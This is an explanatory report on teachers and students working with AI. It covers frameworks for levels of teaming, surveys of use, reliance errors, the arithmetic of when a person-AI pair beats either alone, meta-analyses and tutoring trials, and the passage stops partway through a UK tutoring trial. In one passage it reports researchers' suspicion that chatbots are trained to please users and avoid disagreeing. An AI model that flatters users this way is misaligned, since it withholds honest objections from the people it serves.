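# Human-AI teaming in education: when it helps and when it weakens the judgement of teachers and students

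## What does it mean for people and AI to work as a team in education?

Human-AI teaming in education means that a person and an AI system both contribute to the same piece of teaching or study, such as a lesson plan, an essay mark or a page of algebra. The AI may be a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT, which writes text on request, or older software that picks exercises and checks answers. In *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues (2025) prefer "teaming" to "collaboration" because education researchers define collaboration strictly and have not settled whether exchanges with a machine qualify. The term "team" applies whether or not the pairing improves the work, since a teacher with an AI can do better than either would alone but can also do worse than the AI would alone.

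### One lesson and its decisions

In a hypothetical but ordinary maths lesson, thirty students are solving equations on tablets. Their software chooses each student's next problem, gives feedback on every step, and notifies the teacher when someone falls behind the expected pace. It resembles Cognitive Tutor, a maths program that the education researcher Inge Molenaar describes in the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021).

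A student called Owen has to solve 3(x − 2) = 12. He writes 3x − 2 = 12 and gets 14/3 instead of 6. The software marks his first line wrong, shows a hint and gives him a similar problem. Owen makes the same mistake twice more, and an alert appears on the teacher's screen.

So far the software has marked Owen's line wrong, chosen the next problem and alerted the teacher. It has not established why Owen is stuck. He may believe that the 3 multiplies only the x, or he may be clicking through hints to get to the end. The teacher has to find out, probably by asking him to explain his line, and then choose between spending two minutes at his desk and stopping the whole class because six others have the same trouble. The teacher also has to decide whether to respond to the alert at all when four hands are already up.

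Owen makes decisions too. He decides whether a line looks right before he submits it, and whether to think for another minute or press the hint button. When the screen finally shows a correct answer, he decides whether he now understands brackets or has only got through this one problem.

### Four ways to share the work

In the simplest arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides. Owen's alert is an example, and so is a teacher dashboard, a screen that summarises students' progress and their right and wrong answers. The teacher still has to act on the information, and can make a mistake by trusting a bad alert or ignoring a good one.

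In other cases, the AI drafts and the person approves. A chatbot writes a quiz, an email to parents or comments on an essay, and the teacher edits the text or accepts it as is. The teacher formally has as much authority as with a dashboard, but the job is different because the teacher starts from a complete text. Omissions are harder to notice than errors, and the teacher can end up approving drafts after only a glance.

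People and software can also divide the students or the tasks between them. Molenaar's example is Snappet, a program that selects problems suited to each student, which leaves the teacher free to give longer explanations to those who need them. In hybrid tutoring, software works with every student while a human tutor supervises, edits its messages or steps in. When schools use selective review for marking, they accept the AI's output where it is likely to be right and send the rest to a person. This depends on accurate sorting, because no person looks at the cases that are wrongly left to the software.

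Finally, a student can work with an AI under a teacher's direction. The teacher sets the task, says when students may use the tool and what they must try first, and may choose a tool with guardrails, which are built-in limits such as giving hints but not full answers. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, reviews four randomised trials of AI tutoring and argues for this kind of arrangement, with teachers monitoring and guiding students' use of the software. Burns notes that in three of the trials, the AI complemented people rather than replacing them.

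### What passes to the machine

These arrangements describe who does which job, but not how much people and AI adjust to each other. Cukurova and colleagues offer a five-level scale for that adjustment.

| Level | What passes to the AI | What the teacher still does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | One small, well-defined task | Asks for it and checks the result | Translating a text for students |
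| Situational | Watching the class and summarising the data | Interprets the summary, decides and acts | Turning recordings of group work into a timeline of feedback |
| Operational | Carrying out a plan | Sets the goals, rules and limits | Running a job-training scenario that the teacher wrote |
| Praxical | Adapting later output to the teacher's corrections | Reviews and revises until satisfied | Redrafting student feedback over several rounds |
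| Synergistic | A share in the judgement itself, including the right to object | Defends, revises or drops a decision after argument | Disputing a teacher's proposed feedback, with reasons |

The top row roughly describes what people do when they paste a request into a chatbot. At the situational level, the AI supplies facts about the class that the teacher lacked. At the operational level, it works towards a goal the teacher has stated, and at the praxical level, the teacher's edits change what it produces next. Cukurova and colleagues see a limit to the praxical level, because an AI that only learns from corrections will tend to end up about as good as the person correcting it. The synergistic level is supposed to overcome this limit, because the AI challenges a teacher's instruction when it looks mistaken.

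Cukurova and colleagues searched the research from 2010 to 2025 and selected 103 studies of AI tools for teachers. About 40 of these (39%) used generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Of those 40 or so, 14% involved transactional teaming, 23% situational, 67% operational and 2%, or roughly one study, praxical (a study can count at more than one level). None involved synergistic teaming, which is so far mostly an idea. The researchers suspect that developers train chatbots to please users and so train them not to disagree, though they acknowledge that a teacher can get counterarguments by asking. The absence of synergistic teaming therefore reflects what researchers have studied as much as what the software can do.

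Cukurova and colleagues say explicitly that a higher level doesn't mean better teaching. The scale ranks the exchange between teacher and AI. Researchers who measure performance use "synergy" (or "complementarity") to mean that the pair performs better than either the person or the AI alone. A teacher could have a lively argument with a chatbot and easily end up with a worse lesson. *A Conceptual Framework for Teacher-AI Teaming in Education*, a set of slides by Cukurova, also lists what teachers should gain at each level: very little from transactional use, and more from operational use, where they must spell out rules they would normally apply by feel. These gains are plausible, but they are expectations built into the framework, not measured results.

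Each step up Molenaar's scale takes control away from the teacher, whereas each step up Cukurova's gives the teacher more to do. Molenaar borrows the car industry's six levels of self-driving. At level 0 the teacher controls everything. At level 1 the software supplies information, and at level 2 it takes over particular jobs, such as choosing problems, while the teacher monitors it fully. At level 3, as in Owen's class, it runs more of the lesson and alerts the teacher when one is needed. At level 4 it handles a whole subject area without supervision, and at level 5 it replaces the teacher. Molenaar doubts that the top of the scale is a sensible goal for schools, partly because education aims at much more than subject tutoring.

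### Who uses AI, and for what

Most teachers who use AI use it to draft teaching materials. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 US school teachers in April and May, 62% had used AI for their work. Of those, 69% had used it to make study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials, 52% to plan lessons or units, and only 15% for grading or written feedback. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) gives a similar Gallup figure of 59% for use over the last year. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that educators' use has held steady over the past year.

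According to Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of US teenagers use AI for schoolwork. Of those who do, 63% get answers from it, which they hand in unchanged, reword or improve, and 66% say it helps them understand the work. These groups must overlap, so plenty of students do both.

Little of this use seems to be directed by teachers. In the Ipsos poll, 56% of teachers said their students use AI in the classroom zero days a week. That sample includes teachers of very young children, so it isn't directly comparable with a survey of teenagers, but it suggests that students often use AI without a teacher watching. Only a third of the teachers said their school had a formal AI policy.

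### Teacher judgement and learner judgement

Teacher judgement means a teacher's own decisions about the quality of work, what a student misunderstands and what to do next. For example, a teacher might decide that an essay's argument is sound despite its spelling, work out that a student multiplies only the first term in a bracket, or choose to reteach brackets the next day.

Learner judgement, the student's counterpart to teacher judgement, means deciding whether an answer is right, what one has understood and when to seek help. A student exercises it by substituting an answer of 14/3 into the original equation and seeing that it gives 8 instead of 12. A student who reads a chatbot's clear solution and concludes "I could have done that" is also exercising it, though perhaps badly.

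AI can interfere with teachers' judgement even when they don't use it themselves. Teachers infer what students know from the work students hand in, and 57% of teachers in an Ipsos poll agreed that AI is making it harder for them to assess students' level of knowledge.

People can make two kinds of error when an AI gives them advice. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, such as giving an essay a C because the software proposed a C when it deserved a B. Automation bias is the tendency to do this because the advice comes from a machine. A teacher can also over-rely on the absence of an alert, for example by assuming all is well when a student triggers no alert because they copy every hint and stay on pace. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, such as dismissing an accurate alert because yesterday's was a false alarm. Researchers have to count both errors. If they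 counted only over-reliance, a teacher who rejected every suggestion without judging it would appear to make no errors, and so would a teacher who accepted every suggestion if they counted only under-reliance.

Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, conclude from older research that novices tend to rely on automation too much and experts too little. If that holds in schools, a trainee teacher and a teacher with twenty years' experience need opposite warnings about the same tool. But much of that research comes from fields such as aviation, and Qadir and Mumtaz's own data are YouTube comments, so the conclusion is only a reasonable guess for teachers.

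### Assisted and unaided performance

Assisted performance is how well someone does a task while AI is available. Unaided performance is how well the same person does later without it, and this is the test of learning. People often mistakenly treat assisted performance as evidence of unaided performance.

Suppose Owen has ten equations for homework. Alone, he would get six right. With a chatbot he gets nine right, because he asks for the next line whenever he is unsure about a bracket. Without it, he would have practised by trying something, finding that it failed and correcting it. On Friday's test, with no chatbot, he might get five right where he would otherwise have got seven. The help that improved his homework also made his algebra worse, and he may not notice, because getting nine out of ten feels like understanding. OECD (2026) makes the general point that handing tasks to generative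 AI without pedagogical guidance improves performance but brings no real learning gains.

If the software instead makes Owen attempt each line and then shows him what is wrong with it, he gets more practice and faster correction, and his homework and test scores can both rise. A tool that doesn't give answers might lower his homework score but raise his test score. The effect on his learning depends on which steps the AI takes over and whether he needed to learn them.

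The case for measuring unaided performance is obvious for students but less so for teachers, who will normally still have the AI tomorrow. The best argument for measuring it in teachers comes from "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that Qadir and Mumtaz discuss. Automation leaves people to supervise the machine and deal with its failures, which takes skill, but it also removes the daily practice that maintained the skill. A teacher who approves AI comments on essays for two years still needs to be able to judge an essay in order to catch a bad comment.

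### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers can test whether an AI tool causes any of this with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the tool. Those who don't receive it form the control group, and they carry on as usual or get some other form of help. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the tool. Comparing students who already use the tool with students who don't is less reliable, because keen students, or struggling ones, might be more likely to start using it.

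Say that 200 students enter a lottery. A hundred practise with an AI tutor, the other hundred practise as before, and all of them then sit the same test without AI. The control group averages 60 points and the AI group 63. Whether three points is a lot depends on how widely scores vary, so researchers divide by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group. If the SD is 15 points, about two-thirds of students typically score within 15 points of the average, and the effect is

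(63 − 60) / 15 = 0.2 SD.

An average student in the AI group would then outscore about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the tool had no effect. Expressing results in standard deviations lets readers compare trials that used different tests.

Chance still affects the result. With 100 students in each group, the margin of error on that three-point gap is about four points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly harmful to quite large. Four times as many students would halve the margin. Trials that assign whole classes or schools usually need even more students, because classmates share a teacher and their scores tend to move together.

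Molenaar cites Benjamin Bloom's well-known 1984 finding that one-to-one human tutoring beats ordinary classroom teaching by 2 standard deviations (SD). An effect that size would put the average tutored student above about 98% of the comparison class. The OECD chapter says that 98% of students would do better with a tutor, which isn't quite the same claim. A 2011 re-analysis by Kurt VanLehn lowered the estimated benefit to around 0.75 SD, which is still very large by the standards of education trials.

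Interpreting an effect in SD also requires knowing what the control group did. A trial that compares teachers who have an AI with teachers who don't can show human augmentation, meaning that the person with AI does better than the person alone. To find out whether the AI would do better still without a teacher, researchers need a third group in which it works alone.

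## When does a team do better than the person or the AI alone?

A teacher who checks an AI's work improves it only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. The number of corrections needed depends mostly on how accurate the AI already is.

### Rescued marks and spoiled marks

Suppose software marks 100 short answers as right or wrong, and a teacher looks at each mark before it counts. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of its marks that are correct. Let *p* be the chance that the final mark is right when the AI was right, and *q* the chance that the final mark is right when the AI was wrong. A teacher who accepts everything has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. The team's accuracy is

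*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

The first term is the share of marks that the AI gets right and the teacher keeps, and the second is the share that the AI gets wrong and the teacher corrects. If *a* = 0.80, *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.50, then out of 100 marks the teacher keeps 76 of the 80 correct ones and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The team gets 86 right, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

The team beats the AI when *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q* is greater than *a*. Taking *ap* from both sides leaves

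(1 − *a*)*q* > *a*(1 − *p*),

with the rescued marks on the left and the spoiled ones on the right. At 80% accuracy the AI produces four correct marks for every wrong one, so a teacher who spoils 5% of the correct marks must rescue more than 20% of the wrong ones. At 95% accuracy the ratio is nineteen to one, and the same teacher must rescue more than 95%.

| AI's accuracy | Wrong marks per 100 | Correct marks spoiled (at 5%) | Share of wrong marks to rescue to break even |
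|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| 80% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | 10 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 95% | 5 | 4.75 | 95% |

At 96% the teacher can't win. They spoil 4.8 marks in every hundred and have only 4 to rescue.

For right-or-wrong marks, 1 − *p* is the rate of under-reliance and 1 − *q* the rate of over-reliance. Neither rate can be worked out just from how often someone follows the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows its advice equally often. The pair scores 100% if the person rejects exactly the third that is wrong, but 33% if every rejection falls on correct advice.

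Synergy also requires the pair to beat the person working alone, so the AI has to help people more when it is right than it harms them when it misleads them. A very accurate AI makes it easy for the pair to beat the person alone but hard to beat the AI alone, which is roughly what researchers find.

### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. On average, the pair did better than the person alone (human augmentation, *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23), so there was no synergy.

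Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. With ten people in each group, the correction reduces the estimate by about 4%. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person working with AI scores higher than about 74% of people working alone. The margin of error runs from 0.53 to 0.74 for augmentation. For synergy it runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so the shortfall is small but probably real.

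The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54), but when the person was better, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). Two of the experiments show this difference using the same procedure and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI got 27 of every 100 birds wrong and the pair got only 10 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors (63%).

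Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Thomas Malone says the same in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments didn't test it directly. But the arithmetic supports the same conclusion, because a stronger AI leaves fewer mistakes for people to fix and more correct answers for them to wrongly overrule.

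The kind of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people choose from fixed options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, where people write or draw something, the pair did better (*g* = 0.19), though with only 34 results that gain could be chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks include a lot of routine work, which an AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Proposing marks and alerts counts as a decision task, and writing quizzes and lesson plans as a creation task. The Ipsos poll found that teachers use AI far more for creation tasks. That is mildly encouraging, though few of these experiments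 involved anything like planning a lesson.

Most of the AI in that analysis was older software that sorts or predicts. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone, the team did worse (*g* = −0.35). The studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones, so this is close to an independent confirmation.

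The synergy figure comes from a small part of the evidence, since only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The augmentation figure may be too high, because gains were larger in smaller experiments, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished. Humans checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers per stage.

In the newer analysis, augmentation was larger when the AI was stronger than the person and when the AI explained its answer. Crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less than others. Both augmentation and synergy were greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. None of these results shows cause, because they come from comparing different experiments, with no correction for the number of comparisons. The result on division of labour still deserves attention, because in 2024 only three experiments had assigned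 separate parts of a task in advance, too few to support a conclusion.

Neither analysis gives a separate estimate for education. The agents started partly from four reviews of generative AI in education, so studies of students are probably included, but a teacher can't read 0.53 as the benefit of AI in a classroom. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled results on assisted performance, and they also say that their estimates don't establish effects on learning or on whether people keep their skills.

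### Trained tutors against an AI that is right 80% of the time

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) fills part of that gap with an experiment on a real tutoring judgement. Participants decided whether a tutor's praise was effective, meaning that it was specific and credited effort. "Good job" does not meet that standard. The responses came from a training exercise in which tutors praised a student who had just solved a maths problem. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist decided which responses were effective.

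The 95 participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Everyone took a short lesson on praise, then judged 20 responses in each of five conditions: with no AI, with the AI's verdict alone, and with the verdict plus written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The verdicts came from GPT-4, which got up to 88% right in testing, but the researchers chose the examples so that it was right on exactly 16 of every 20.

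Chen and colleagues report each group's rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, which give *p* and *q* directly. The figures below are averages across the four conditions with AI.

| | Trained tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| *p* (right when the AI was right) | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| *q* (right when the AI was wrong) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Correct verdicts spoiled, per 100 | 14.5 | 8.6 |
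| Wrong verdicts rescued, per 100 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| *q* needed to match the AI | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Both groups would have scored 80% by accepting every AI verdict. For every hundred responses, the tutors caught about two more of the AI's errors than the non-tutors did, but they also rejected about six more correct verdicts.

The tutors objected to 21 of every hundred AI verdicts, compared with 13 for the non-tutors. They were no worse at choosing when to object, since about seven in ten objections were mistaken in both groups. The tutors followed the AI about 79% of the time, almost exactly as often as it was right, and could have scored 99% if they had chosen the right verdicts to reject.

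The tutors' scepticism was a bad habit with this AI. If both groups behaved as they did here with a less accurate AI, the tutors would do better than the other group once its accuracy fell below about 58%. A tutor who has mostly used unreliable software might reasonably be sceptical, and nobody told these tutors how accurate the AI would be overall. However, it was right on the first five tasks by design, which should have encouraged trust.

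Another explanation for both groups' results is that they had little knowledge to add where the AI needed help. Without AI, the tutors were right on only 48% of the responses that the AI got wrong, and the non-tutors on 46%, which is no better than guessing. Seeing the AI's wrong verdicts lowered their accuracy on these responses to 30% and 20%, respectively. Even so, a tutor who accepted every correct verdict and judged the rest as accurately as tutors did without AI would have been right about 90% of the time overall.

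The results fit the pattern that Qadir and Mumtaz drew from older research, in which novices trust automation too much and experts too little. But the tutors had limited expertise. Their average age was 22, and without AI they did no better than the non-tutors. The experiment shows how people with some training treat an AI's advice on one narrow judgement, so we can't infer from it what a teacher with twenty years' experience would do with an essay.

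Across both groups, neither written reasons nor highlighting had a significant effect on accuracy. Written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong. Among tutors, adding reasons to the bare verdict raised *p* from 0.79 to 0.84 and lowered *q* from 0.34 to 0.25. Highlighting had no clear effect on reliance. Explanations also slowed tutors down, from about 6 seconds per response with the bare verdict to 10 to 12 seconds.

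*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers, which fits the result on division of labour.

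### A bigger claim, measured against the person

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports much larger gains. Its analysis covers 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. Accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Riedl and Weidmann call this "AI synergy", but they measure the gains against the person's accuracy alone, so the figures show human augmentation. A person who copied every answer from a better AI would also show a large gain on this measure.

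The claim that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone relies on a score of 71% for the chatbot, which depends on how it is tested. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), the source of the data, tested GPT-4o in several ways. In one test, it saw a few sample questions and had to reply with a single letter, and its scores over the 396 questions average 71%. In another, it could write out an answer in its own way, as chatbots normally do, and it averaged about 87%. People working with GPT-4o averaged about 78%, which is higher than the chatbot scored in the single-letter test but lower than it scored when it could answer normally.

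Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone, writing freely, did significantly better than the person-AI pairs on four of the five sets of questions. On the fifth, moral reasoning, neither was clearly better. With Llama, the pairs scored higher overall than the model alone, but they did not clearly beat both the model and the person on any single set of questions.

In over 300 conversations, people working with GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to a question that the chatbot always got right alone. The chatbot had given them the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations, so most of the errors didn't come from people overruling it. Often the person had left out part of the question or asked a slightly different one. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, which probably made this more common, but teachers leave things out too. A teacher who asks for equations without saying that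 the class hasn't met negative numbers will get a worse worksheet than the chatbot could have written.

This limits the formula to cases such as a proposed mark or an alert, where the AI has produced its output before the person looks. In a conversation, the person's questions affect whether the AI's answers are right.

Riedl and Weidmann do have evidence that the pairs did more than copy. They used a statistical model, this time with the chatbots' free-text scores, to identify cases where the person and the AI would each probably fail alone. In those cases, the pairs beat the better partner by 4.6 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.9 to 8.1. They also report gains on questions "the AI could not solve alone", but this evidence is weaker because they used the one-letter test to identify those questions.

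### Pairs that did beat both

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed a second dataset, published by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021, which shows clearer cases of synergy. People judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Those in the AI group saw a fixed answer with an explanation and couldn't ask follow-up questions. The reported accuracies are enough to calculate *p* and *q*. The last row shows the tutors from the praise experiment for comparison.

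| Task | AI alone | People alone | People alone, where the AI is wrong | *p* | *q* | *q* needed | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | 88% | 81% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 91% |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 82% | 86% | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 89% |
| LSAT questions | 65% | 58% | 59% | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 69% |
| Tutors judging praise | 80% | 70% | 48% | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 72% |

The fourth column explains most of the difference. People could easily spot the AI's mistakes about book and beer reviews, but not its mistakes about praise. The beer reviews show that people don't have to be better than the AI overall, as long as they are good at the cases it gets wrong.

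On each of the 23 items the AI got wrong, even people in the successful pairs did worse after seeing its answer than people working alone. The pairs still succeeded overall because they started from such a high level. The LSAT result is also uncertain. The test had only 20 questions, and Riedl and Weidmann estimate that the pair's advantage might disappear on a different set.

*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) compared teachers alone, an AI alone and the two together at marking essays. Five experienced English teachers and ten preservice teachers marked 50 exam essays by Chinese high school students. They marked each essay first without the AI's help, then saw the AI's score, confidence and reasons, and could change their mark. The researchers measured agreement with the official marks on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements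 count more than small ones.

The experienced teachers scored higher with the AI (0.773) than they did alone (0.712) or the AI did by itself (0.730), but with only five teachers the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The preservice teachers improved more, from 0.526 to 0.661, but still scored below the AI. A school that wanted only the most accurate marks would therefore have done better to use the AI's scores than the preservice teachers' revised ones. The experienced teachers may have improved on the AI's scores, and one possible reason is that they recorded their own marks first. But nobody in the experiment saw the AI's marks first, so we can't tell whether the order helped.

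### What a teacher adds that accuracy doesn't count

Chen and colleagues say their results raise the question of whether education needs human intervention in decisions like these at all. That's a fair question on accuracy alone, but an accuracy score counts every error equally, and in a school some errors are far worse than others.

Suppose software reads 100 pieces of student writing and handles 95 correctly. Four of its errors are marks that are slightly too high or low, and the fifth is a missed passage in which a child hints at being hurt at home. A teacher who checks everything catches that passage but makes eight small slips, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92%. If the school counts a small slip as 1 and the missed passage as 50, the weighted total of errors falls from 54 to 8. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures of this kind for high-stakes work, where people may be worth including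 because they prevent rare but serious errors. The school still has to find out whether its teachers catch those errors, because a teacher who is tired by the ninetieth essay might miss them.

Accuracy also depends on who wrote the answer key. In the praise experiment, the two senior tutors agreed well but not perfectly before the learning scientist settled their differences, so some of the objections counted as mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements about borderline praise. That probably doesn't account for the tutors' poor result, since a great many of those objections would have to be right. Such disagreement matters more for essays, where good markers often differ.

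A correct mark can still fail to give students what they wanted from handing in their work. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a teacher describes asking students whether AI could grade all their work. They all said no, because they wanted to know that the teacher was reading it. One classroom's answer is weak evidence about students in general, and some may prefer a fast comment to a late one. Teachers in the same study said that AI feedback was useful only if it matched how they would respond themselves.

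Teachers also learn about their students by marking their work. A teacher who marks thirty sets of equations may notice that six students multiply only the first term in a bracket, and change the next lesson to address it. If software marks the same work equally well but the teacher sees only the totals, the next lesson may not change. None of these experiments measured what the person knew about the students afterwards.

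## Does tutoring improve when an AI advises the tutor or drafts the messages?

Two randomised trials have tested AI support for human tutors who teach maths by text chat. In the first, the tutor wrote to the student and could ask the AI for suggestions. In the second, the AI drafted every message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it. In both trials, students whose tutors had AI support did somewhat better than students whose tutors worked alone, though the gain in the second trial could be due to chance. Neither trial tested how well the tutors could teach afterwards without the AI.

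Trials like these are still scarce. The SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by a Stanford research group, covers 52 studies that can show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Studies of AI for students have increased the fastest, outpacing studies of AI for the people who teach them.

### Suggestions on request

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a tool built into the chat platform of FEV Tutor, an American tutoring company. The tutor and student share a problem display, a whiteboard and a chat window. The tutor also has a button that calls up AI suggestions, which the student never sees.

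Suppose Owen, who turned 3(x − 2) = 12 into 3x − 2 = 12, is in the chat. His tutor can answer him unaided or press the button. If the tutor presses it, the software replaces the names in the ten most recent chat messages with placeholders and sends the messages to OpenAI's GPT-4, along with the lesson topic and instructions based on how experienced teachers respond to mistakes. In an earlier project called Bridge, researchers had asked such teachers to think aloud while deciding what to say to a student, and had turned that reasoning into guidance for the model.

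The tutor then sees three suggested replies, each following a different strategy. One might ask Owen to work out 3(x − 2) and 3x − 2 when x is 5, which gives 9 and 13. Another might work through a similar equation. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for a new version or choose a different strategy from a menu. The menu includes giving the solution, showing a worked example, making a small correction, setting a similar problem, simplifying the question, confirming a right answer and encouraging the student.

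The tutor still has to judge what kind of help Owen needs, because some of the options on the menu are poor. Giving him the solution would get him past this equation without showing whether he understands brackets. The tutor also has information that GPT-4 lacks, because the model receives only the recent chat and not the whiteboard.

### What the 2024 trial found

The trial ran from 27 March to 17 May 2024 and tested a model that much stronger ones have since replaced. FEV Tutor selected 900 tutors, half of whom were randomly given access to the tool. According to *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, 783 of them taught at least one student in the trial, 388 with the tool and 395 without. Of the 1,534 eligible students, 1,013 attended a session. The students were in grades 3 to 6 at nine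 schools in the southern US, and all had scored below grade level the year before.

Near the end of a session, students took an "exit ticket", a short test on the day's topic that they had to pass before moving on. Tutors weren't allowed to help. Students passed in 62% of sessions when tutors worked alone and in 66% when tutors had the tool. The margin of error on that gain is about three points. The study randomly assigned tutors rather than sessions, so a few unusually good tutors in one group could distort the result, but an analysis that allows for such differences still found a gain of 3.7 points.

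Tutors with access to the tool used it in only about 30% of their sessions, and roughly four in ten never used it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 points, which is roughly the four-point gain divided by the share of sessions with any use. This assumes that having access made no difference in the other sessions. If tutors learned from the suggestions and taught better even when they weren't using the tool, as the researchers hope, then the 14-point estimate is too high.

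Students of the lowest-rated third of tutors seemed to benefit most. Their pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, while the rate for students of the least experienced third rose from 61% to 68%. This would fit with the tool passing on techniques that better tutors already have. But the evidence that students of weaker tutors gained more than others is weak. In a model that also accounts for tutors' experience, the gain was about six points larger for the lowest-rated tutors than for the highest-rated, with a margin of error of about seven points.

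The researchers also trained software to sort the tutors' messages by teaching strategy. Tutors with the tool had 10% higher odds of prompting a student to explain their thinking and about 9% lower odds of giving generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!" The SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* reports the first difference as ten percentage points, which would be a much larger change. Tutors sent nearly 60 messages per session, and only about 3% of them prompted students to explain, so 10% higher odds means about one extra prompt every six sessions.

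So few extra questions seem unlikely to have produced the whole gain, even if most of them fell in the sessions where tutors used the tool. The tool may also have improved tutors' explanations. In interviews with 18 tutors, they praised its clear wording, for example on the difference between a mean and a median, though some found its replies "too smart" for the children and had to simplify them. The trial tested the whole package of suggestions, so we can't tell how much the extra questions or better explanations contributed to the gain.

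Passing an exit ticket shows what a student can do without help, but only minutes after being taught. The researchers found no effect on end-of-year maths tests and hadn't expected one, because students kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, and most had almost no exposure to it. From the link between exit tickets and test scores in an earlier year, they predict that a full year with the tool would add 0.024 SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 51st. This assumes that passing more exit tickets causes higher scores, but passing may just be a sign of a stronger student.

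The tool was cheap, however. J-PAL puts the fees for the AI model at about $1,420 for 388 tutors over two months, which the researchers scale up to about $20 per tutor per year, compared with at least $4,800 a year to coach a teacher. The $20 excludes the cost of building the software and training tutors to use it, but if the full cost is close to that, even a small gain could be worth the money. FEV Tutor added the tool to all its sessions after the trial, but the company was no longer active by January 2025.

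### Drafts for approval

A year later, a trial in five UK secondary schools had the AI draft the tutors' messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi, a maths platform, in their normal lessons from May to June 2025. The AI was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained further for teaching. The 17 tutors were qualified teachers, most with more than ten years' experience, so they had more expertise than those in the American trial or the praise experiment.

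Eedi's questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, and each wrong answer matches a known misconception. 91 students had been randomly assigned to receive a written hint about their mistake when they got the first question on a topic wrong. The other 74 entered a chat instead, and for each new chat the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

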